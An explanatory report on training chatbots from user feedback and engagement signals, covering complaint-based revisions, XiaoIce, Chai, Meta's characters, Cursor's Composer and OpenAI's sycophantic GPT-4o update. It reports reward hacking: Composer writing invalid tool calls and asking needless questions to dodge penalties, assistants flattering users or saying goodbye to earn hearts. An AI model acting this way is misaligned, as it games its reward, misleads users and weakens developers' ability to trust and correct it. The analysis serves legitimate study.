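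A reward model also directly compared the replies GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the reply written with the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was given the complaint as well, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. However, the comparison was biased towards the replies written without the complaint, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those from scratch. For the others, it also had the weaker model's reply and may have kept some of that reply's faults.

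### Repairing damaged answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the feedback was fine and the automatic judges were at fault. To test this on answers with known mistakes, they took answers to 500 difficult requests from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways: reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical step. In one example, the original answer contains a database command that deletes inactive accounts, and the damaged version omits the condition, so the command deletes every account. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and judged 92% to be clearly wrong.

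Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each mistake. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both models saw the damaged answer each time, which makes this comparison fairer than Liu and colleagues'. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it.

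| Data | Model revising the answer | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Damaged answers | Qwen3-8B (small) | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

Even vague complaints helped with the damaged answers. Telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, and telling it what the problem was, without the solution, raised it to about 66%.

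Next, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. For the real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision made without the complaint in 55% of cases and the one made with it in 33%. Both revisions may have fixed the problem, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue and the other had not. Gemini chose the revision that had resolved the issue in only 34% of the large model's 215 such cases and 54% of the small model's 274.

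The researchers think style skewed the judge's choices. Without a complaint to work from, the models changed tone and formatting more and content less. Another of their results supports this explanation. The judge chose the original answers over the damaged ones at least 96% of the time. It could evidently detect the mistakes when nothing else had changed, but often missed them, or gave them too little weight, when the answers also differed in other ways.

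The judge did better when it was much more capable than the model revising the answers. On decisive cases from the damaged answers, it was right 81% of the time for the small model but 55% for the large one. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it was right 95% of the time. So automatic judges aren't always biased against feedback, but the bias is worst when the judge and the model have similar abilities. Developers of leading models often face this problem because they don't have a much stronger model to use as a judge.

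### How good is the evidence?

The results for damaged answers are convincing evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model repair an answer. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge about which revisions had fixed it (kappa = 0.81).

The results for real complaints are much weaker. Agreement between the judge and the human annotator fell to a kappa of 0.24. If each had accepted 80% of the revisions, for instance, they would have agreed on about 76% of them, compared with 68% by chance. The same judgements determined which revision counted as the right one for the 34% and 54% figures, so in some cases where the judge seemed to make a mistake, the revision it preferred may have been better.

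The test also favours feedback by design. A revision passes if it does what the complaint asked, and only one of the two models had access to the complaint. If a user wrongly insists that vegetable stock contains meat, a recipe that drops the stock will count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that doing what a real user asked doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

They also filtered the complaints, keeping only the 47.9% that their classifier labelled as relevant to everyone who makes the same request. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, so their models also learned from complaints about personal taste. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this does some harm. Their model scored 64.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when they trained optional preferences into its default behaviour along with the necessary corrections, and 66.4% when they handled the preferences separately. Both papers'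 conclusions could therefore be correct for the data they used.

Liu and colleagues' result is partly due to the judge not seeing the complaint. When their reward model was shown it, the model scored the replies written using the complaint much higher, but those replies still didn't win. A general bias against feedback also doesn't explain why training on complaints raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both.

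The biggest gap is between revising and training. A model revising an answer can use a complaint about that answer, but after training it has to avoid similar mistakes on new requests before anyone complains. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that models can often correct themselves after a follow-up message, and their self-distillation results suggest that training can make some of this improvement last. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, though they expect their findings to carry over to training.

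Li and colleagues did train models on real feedback, and one of their tests, IFEval, doesn't rely on an automatic judge. It consists of instructions, such as word limits, that a program can check. The larger of their two models improved from about 65.9% to 69.7%. Only 1.4 points of that gain came from learning the necessary corrections, and the rest came from a separate component that learned when to apply optional preferences. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, barely changed. The IFEval gain is evidence that training on complaints can help, but it doesn't show how much the complaints themselves contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't compare this training with training on revisions written without the complaints.

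### What would settle the dispute?

Jin and colleagues came closest to the needed comparison when they tested RLHI with and without feedback. The feedback helped when the judge knew the user's history but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. This result fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' argument that judges undervalue feedback when they don't know what the user wanted, and it also fits the view that feedback mainly teaches a model personal preferences.

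A better experiment would start with recent complaints about the model to be trained. Experts would check which complaints are correct and apply to everyone. The model would then revise each criticised reply three times: with the complaint, without it, and with a complaint from an unrelated conversation. It would see its original reply every time. The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of revisions and test all three on new requests.

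Automatic judges shouldn't decide the result. Programs could check code and calculations, and experts could look for the specific mistakes users had complained about. The people who made the complaints could also compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They would need about 800 comparisons to reliably distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the copy trained with the real complaints should make fewer of the mistakes users complained about, even if automatic judges don't prefer it. If it does no better than the copy trained without complaints, the model could have learned as much by revising its own replies.

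This experiment would still miss mistakes that users don't mention. To estimate how common those are, experts would also have to check a random sample of replies that drew no complaint.

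## How have social chatbots been trained to keep people talking?

Makers of social chatbots have used people's willingness to keep talking to guide design, choose between replies and filter training data. Microsoft's XiaoIce team judged new features partly by how long conversations lasted. Chai Research, which runs a popular chat app, predicted whether users would write back and sent the reply it rated most likely to get a response. Meta made similar predictions for its AI characters but did not use them in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. All three companies reported large gains in engagement, but none of their papers measured whether users were better off.

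Developers of social chatbots often treat engagement as the goal itself and not just as a sign of quality, because small talk, unlike a recipe, can't be judged right or wrong independently of the user's opinion.

### XiaoIce's conversation target

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion for casual conversation and emotional support. By July 2018 it had 660 million users on more than 40 platforms, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They measured its success mainly by conversation turns per session (CPS).

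Zhou and colleagues knew that CPS was easy to inflate, so they averaged it over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people will want to talk to it again. A weather feature ends the conversation quickly but gives people a reason to return.

Zhou and colleagues described XiaoIce as a multi-turn optimisation problem. At each turn the chatbot chooses a skill or a reply, receives a reward from the user's response, and tries to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session (CPS). But no algorithm optimised the whole system this way. Engineers wrote many of the rules by hand, trained the other components separately, and used live tests to decide what to keep. Zhou and colleagues left joint training with reinforcement learning for future work.

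So CPS was mainly a metric for designers, not a reward for training a model. Engineers who see a metric rise can ask why, and can drop a feature that works by annoying people. A training algorithm adjusts the model towards replies that score well, for whatever reason. But a team that keeps whatever lengthens conversations is also selecting for long conversations, so the difference is partly one of speed. XiaoIce's team released a new skill nearly every week for years.

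One component of XiaoIce detected signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see", and changed the subject. In a one-month test, it raised the average number of conversation turns per session (CPS) in ordinary chat by 0.5. In an example from the paper, a user complains of being bored and later says they are going to bed. XiaoIce replies that it will be dreaming of its favourite singer. The user asks about the singer, then stays to hear a song and request a reminder about concert tickets.

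XiaoIce was also trained towards this target using human labels. Annotators scored a possible reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if likely to keep it going and 2 if likely to drive it forward. They also considered whether the reply was relevant, empathetic and in character. When a user mentioned a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1, while an invitation to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2. The model that ranked XiaoIce's replies was trained on 50,000 conversations labelled this way.

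To train the feature that comments on users' photos, the team automatically rated comments by how often users had followed up on them, which is close to a user-reaction reward. In a live test, the feature doubled the CPS of conversations that contained images.

XiaoIce's average number of conversation turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in August 2016, and was still 23 two versions later. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 1 to 3 for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people. The comparison with assistants is not very informative, since a good assistant finishes the job quickly. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) also reports an average of 23 turns, and a longest session of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours.

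CPS didn't always rise with popularity. When the team tested a module that tracked users' emotions and opinions on the social network Weibo, CPS didn't change significantly, but the number of active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

Zhou and colleagues were trying to lengthen conversations with XiaoIce, but they also worried that people might become addicted to it or cut themselves off from others. To shorten conversations for the heaviest users, they limited each session to 30 minutes, which forced users to take breaks. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed to someone who started a long conversation at 2 a.m. The paper doesn't report whether these measures helped.

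### Chai's reward for another message

Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Their version was trained further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made the chatbot dull.

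Irvine and colleagues labelled the chatbot's replies in three ways. One of these, the continuation label, counted a reply as good if the user went on to send at least *K* more messages. With *K* = 1, this is BlenderBot's "replied" rule. If a user answers four replies and leaves after the fifth, only the fifth reply is bad with *K* = 1, but the fourth is bad too with *K* = 2. They found that *K* = 2 worked better, so their preferred label depends on one more user message than a one-turn reward does.

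The retry label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to regenerate it. The last label came from one-to-four-star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Only the continuation label depends on whether the user writes again, and the content of the user's message doesn't affect it.

A small reward model then learned to predict these labels from the conversation and the reply. At each turn, GPT-J usually generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Pang and colleagues had also selected replies without changing the chatbot, but Chai sent the chosen replies to real users.

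Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. Reward models trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51% with the continuation label and by 21% with the retry label. A model trained on star ratings to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars added about 10%, while one that predicted whether it would get the full four added about 1%, which was within the margin of error. Avoiding poor replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

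Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, not how good the replies were, so these gains don't contradict the BlenderBot experiment, in which outside judges saw no improvement from the "replied" rule. Nobody independently judged the replies Chai chose, so the longer conversations could have come from better replies or from replies that were simply hard to leave unanswered.

A 30-day test gives a better idea of what each label rewards. Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and checked how many were still using the app a month later. The table shows percentage changes compared with the group that had no reward model.

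| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most increased retention the least. The difference in retention between the first two rows is about twice its combined margin of error, so it could be partly luck. But the result makes sense, because people stop writing for many reasons, while someone who regenerates a reply almost certainly wanted a different one. Zhou and colleagues had warned that a long conversation doesn't necessarily mean the user will return.

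Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

The paper reads like a draft. It gives the benefit of *K* = 2 as "X%" instead of a number, and its headline gain of 70% in conversation length is larger than any figure in its tables. The retention figures are also relative, so a 30% improvement could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10. Still, the live tests randomly assigned users to large groups, and the results leave little doubt that a reward model trained on users' behaviour can keep people talking.

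Such a reward also favours companies that already have many users. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5 points.

Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, reports that Chai later reached 1.4 million daily users and was deploying more than 100 models a week. The company had cut its testing cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours. A test that short can measure conversation length but not whether people still use the app after a month, and Chai's experiment had shown that the two can diverge.

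### Meta's characters

Meta went further than Chai by changing the model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started with Llama 3.1, its 70-billion-parameter language model, and produced 15 versions. It developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by March 2025.

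The goal was to raise two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. Nie and colleagues don't specify the units, so this example assumes that periods are days and engagement is measured in messages. Over a week, one user sends 70 messages across all seven days, another sends 2 messages on one day, and a third sends none. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 38%, and depth is 72/2, or 36 messages.

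If the second user gives up, depth rises to 70 messages even though nobody has talked more. Breadth falls to 33%, so it helps to have both measures.

The team couldn't directly score a single reply using a week of user behaviour, so it built reward models as substitutes. The main reward came from annotators, who read a character's description and a conversation and chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta's annotators also flagged needless refusals, repetitive phrases and replies that were out of character, but their central task was to predict what users would find engaging. In ordinary RLHF, paid raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful and accurate.

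It is hard to judge which of two replies is better. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same replies, a trained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, hardly more than an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the model's accuracy from about 67% to 71%. The reward models also quickly became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 was right on about 73% of September's comparisons but only 57% of October's.

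The team trained other models to predict what users would do after a reply. These covered heart, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback, and whether the user continued:

*p*(continue) = P(the user writes again within 10 minutes | *x*, *y*).

This is a one-turn reward, and like Chai's label it does not depend on the content of the next message. "Tell me more" and "What is wrong with you?" both count as continuing. A user who comes back after 11 minutes counts as having left.

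### One reply at a time

Each new version began with conversations that users had had with earlier versions. A model wrote several replies to each conversation, and a reward model scored them. If the best reply scored high enough, it became a training example for the next version to imitate. Nie and colleagues call this rejection sampling. They then used DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, and finished with reinforcement learning.

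In the reinforcement learning stage, the conversation history was fixed and the model wrote only the last reply. The exchange ended once the reward model had scored that reply. The team therefore did not have to simulate the user's response, but the model never had to continue a conversation that its own replies had affected.

The fixed histories worked better when they were recent. In a live comparison, a model trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on older conversations. Recent histories are closer to on-policy data because they contain the situations that the current model's own replies lead to.

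Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emoji couldn't earn a reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Each reward applied to a single reply, but Meta judged whole versions of the model by how users behaved over a week. For every major update, it gave the new model to about 10% of users and compared them with a control group. A habit in the model's replies that brought people back over several days could therefore help a version succeed, even if no single reply had received a reward for it.

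### Eight launches and one failure

The table shows how each public version changed engagement compared with the model in use at the time. The last two columns show how often the annotator-trained reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, first on users' conversations and then on internal testers'.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on users' conversations | Preferred on internal conversations |
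|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, although they report seven. Version 8 slightly reduced breadth and version 12 reduced depth, so each measure rose in seven launches. Several of the small changes are within the margin of error, but the depth gains of 11% to 19% for versions 11, 13 and 14 are outside it.

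Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and version 10 let characters send them unprompted. Nie and colleagues call the unprompted pictures the main source of version 10's gain.

Version 12 had the highest reward model score on users' conversations and the worst result for depth. The team concluded that the training had overfitted, pushing the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. This is reward hacking, and the reward came from paid annotators, not users' reactions.

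Afterwards the team decided that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The evidence for that limit is thin. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful, even though the paper says that every version after the twelfth respected it. Version 12 stood out more for the gap between its two scores, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14. A large gap may be the better warning sign, but one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

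### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

In a small study, *p*(continue) and the thumbs-up prediction largely matched the annotator-trained reward model on which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged user signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because of four biases that a model could exploit. The paper gives no figures for the size of these biases.

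The bias they call delayed feedback arises because users rarely press thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful question, and wait until it gives them a concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions. This bias probably doesn't affect *p*(continue), since a question invites a reply. If anything, rewarding *p*(continue) would lead to too many questions, as in Jaques and colleagues' early experiments.

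Thumbs-up reactions also cause ending bias, because people tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model then learns that users approve of flattery and pleasantries, which Nie and colleagues connect with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Using *p*(continue) as the reward probably creates the opposite problem. A polite goodbye usually comes just before the user leaves, so it would score badly, and a character could score higher by making it awkward to leave, as some companion apps do with manipulative farewells.

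For every signal, the share of positive labels varies by activity, because users react differently to, say, romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose users write back after 95% of replies in romantic role-play and 60% of replies to image requests. A reward model can then predict fairly well whether users will write back just by recognising the activity, without learning what makes a reply good. In reinforcement learning, a character might raise its score by responding to a picture request with flirtation.

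The last bias is confounding by earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed the previous 20 messages will probably write again even after a dull one. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave too much weight to how happy the user already was and too little to the latest reply. This is especially unhelpful when all the candidate replies follow the same history, because the user's earlier mood can't explain why one candidate is better than another. The remaining differences in their scores may be mostly noise, which training would amplify.

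Meta still used *p*(continue) and the thumbs-up prediction as additional scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. As with BlenderBot, choosing among replies from an existing model limits the harm a flawed reward model can do. But the selected replies became training examples, so predictions about whether users would continue helped shape Meta's characters. Nie and colleagues describe the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question and encourage others to work on it.

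In internal tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and the model refused fewer harmless requests. The paper lists scores for maths, coding, tone and formatting, but includes no measure of loneliness, dependence or whether people were glad they had spent more time with the characters. A 19% increase in depth could be good or bad for users, depending on what the extra conversation replaced.

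### What other companies have disclosed

Other makers of companion chatbots have published much less. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companies, as opaque.

Character.AI puts its Kaiju models through supervised training and "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" before release, according to a summary of a company post (Ellis, 2025, *Character.AI's Kaiju*). The summary presents this training as part of making the models safe. The feedback could be star ratings, regenerated replies, next messages or time spent in the app. These would create different incentives, so the statement doesn't establish whether Character.AI trains its models to prolong conversations.

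Replika says it closely monitors its model and intervenes when necessary to uphold values such as safety and honesty, which describes supervision rather than a reward. Zhou and colleagues note that Replika open-sourced an early version of its system, which combined stored replies with newly generated ones. This is little evidence of how the company trains its current models.

Even the more open companies have not published everything. Meta published formulas for breadth and depth but did not specify exactly which behaviour counts as engagement. Chai released the anonymised conversations and labels used in its 2023 experiments, which makes its early work the easiest to check.

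### Rules on engagement-seeking design

Most legal limits concern how a chatbot behaves toward users, not how a company trains it. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use. That requirement came much closer to restricting a reward like *p*(continue), but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

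A second California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of certain safety protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Training a chatbot to get another message from the user wouldn't normally meet that test by itself, though the resulting behaviour might.

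Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would forbid companies to design humanlike chatbots with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling users psychologically or making them addicted. A company that rewards its chatbot for continued conversation could argue that it has none of these goals, even if some users become dependent.

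## What happened when assistants were trained on live user reactions?

Training on live reactions improved the measures developers tracked, but the assistants also learned unhelpful ways to score well. Cursor's coding agent drew fewer dissatisfied messages, but at one point it learned to avoid risky edits. Meta's assistant received up to 28% more heart reactions, but it became less helpful and said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, although users in early tests had seemed to like it.

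Only Cursor's signals included the user's next message. Meta used heart emoji and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their results only partly apply to rewards computed from next messages.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first tried this kind of training on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The signal was whether the user accepted the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

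0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also took account of the suggestion's size and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

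Jackson and colleagues then applied the approach to Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit code. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turn the users' responses into rewards and use these to adjust the model. They release the new version if it shows no serious decline on a set of tests. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the whole cycle takes about five hours.

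Working this fast keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues expected older data to increase the risk of overcorrection, because training on old complaints can keep discouraging a behavior the agent has already stopped overdoing.

In live tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the change is relative and 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% would do so afterward. That gain is small, but a team that can release several versions a day could accumulate many such gains.

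In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures such reactions when it compares versions of the software around the model. The company checks what fraction of the agent's changes remains in the user's code after fixed periods. It also has a language model read the user's response to the agent's first output. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the full formula for Composer's training reward, so it may combine these signals differently.

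### Two ways to avoid a bad score

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request, called a tool call, in an exact format. The training software originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. The developers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

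In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so bad code could lower its score but a question couldn't. Some questions are useful, since a request to "tidy up the login page" could mean several things. But nothing in the reward would eventually favour an edit over another question, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the editing rate stabilised, though they don't describe the new formula.

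Both hacks relied on an action that carried no penalty. The developers of Tab included such an action deliberately, so that the model could show nothing when its confidence was low. Composer's users have asked for work, so letting Composer avoid attempting it without penalty undermines the training.

User reactions are only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main reinforcement learning run in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication and a penalty for leaving to-do items unfinished. The developers also test whether the model avoids making edits when a user has only asked a question, which is the opposite fault to asking too many questions. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin,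 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, available in large numbers and related to long-term satisfaction. Heart reactions are rare, but Meta's assistant has so many users that the researchers could still collect 100,000 replies that had received one.

They also compared people's first-day reactions with whether those people were still using the assistant in the second week. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. If half of all new users stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. Ten points is a very large difference for a reaction that appears on about 0.1% of messages. People who already like the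 assistant may give more hearts and stay longer, so the comparison doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate

P(heart | *x*, *y*).

The reward model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that these versions had produced in live tests. But none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so this result doesn't show how reliable the score remains once a model is trained to raise it.

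The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to correct the low scores. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

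### What happened when hearts counted for more

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

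| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

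Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their replies stayed about the same length. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The new versions ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

People often give a heart when they are already leaving a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, even though the farewells hadn't caused the hearts. In one example, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Nie and colleagues reported the same bias towards endings in thumbs-up ratings for Meta's characters.

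Han and colleagues preferred the version with the lower weight. They suggested rewarding a future model for hearts only when its helpfulness score is also high, but they didn't test this. The paper's summary presents the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, even though the version with that gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness. The scale of such scores is arbitrary, so it is hard to tell how noticeable that drop would be. The researchers also don't report whether more users stayed, although the link between hearts and staying was one of their main reasons for choosing hearts.

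### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used. It also changed the model's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

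A calculation with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward is 0.7 for an honest answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the reward based on thumbs is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main reward has a weight of 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w*,

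which means *w* > 0.4. A modest weight on thumbs leaves the honest answer ahead, but a slightly higher one reverses the order. Any other change that weakens the main reward brings the reversal closer, so thumbs needn't be the only cause. The Decoder also notes that the version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own.

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of rating was part of the training reward, so the A/B test was a poor way to check whether that reward was misleading.

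Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". In a *New York Times* investigation, which appears in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it felt off, but accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, while The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that the team found HH too sycophantic.

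By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

### How OpenAI changed its use of feedback

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good. By August, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It didn't explain whether thumbs ratings still contributed to the training reward.

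In its August statement, OpenAI also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had done well on daily returns, according to employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. Looking beyond the next rating therefore might not have exposed the problem, at least in a short test.

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. It reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. This method doesn't depend on users objecting to flattery, but developers have to know which fault to look for.

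### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They add, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but developers still have to find out whether it does.

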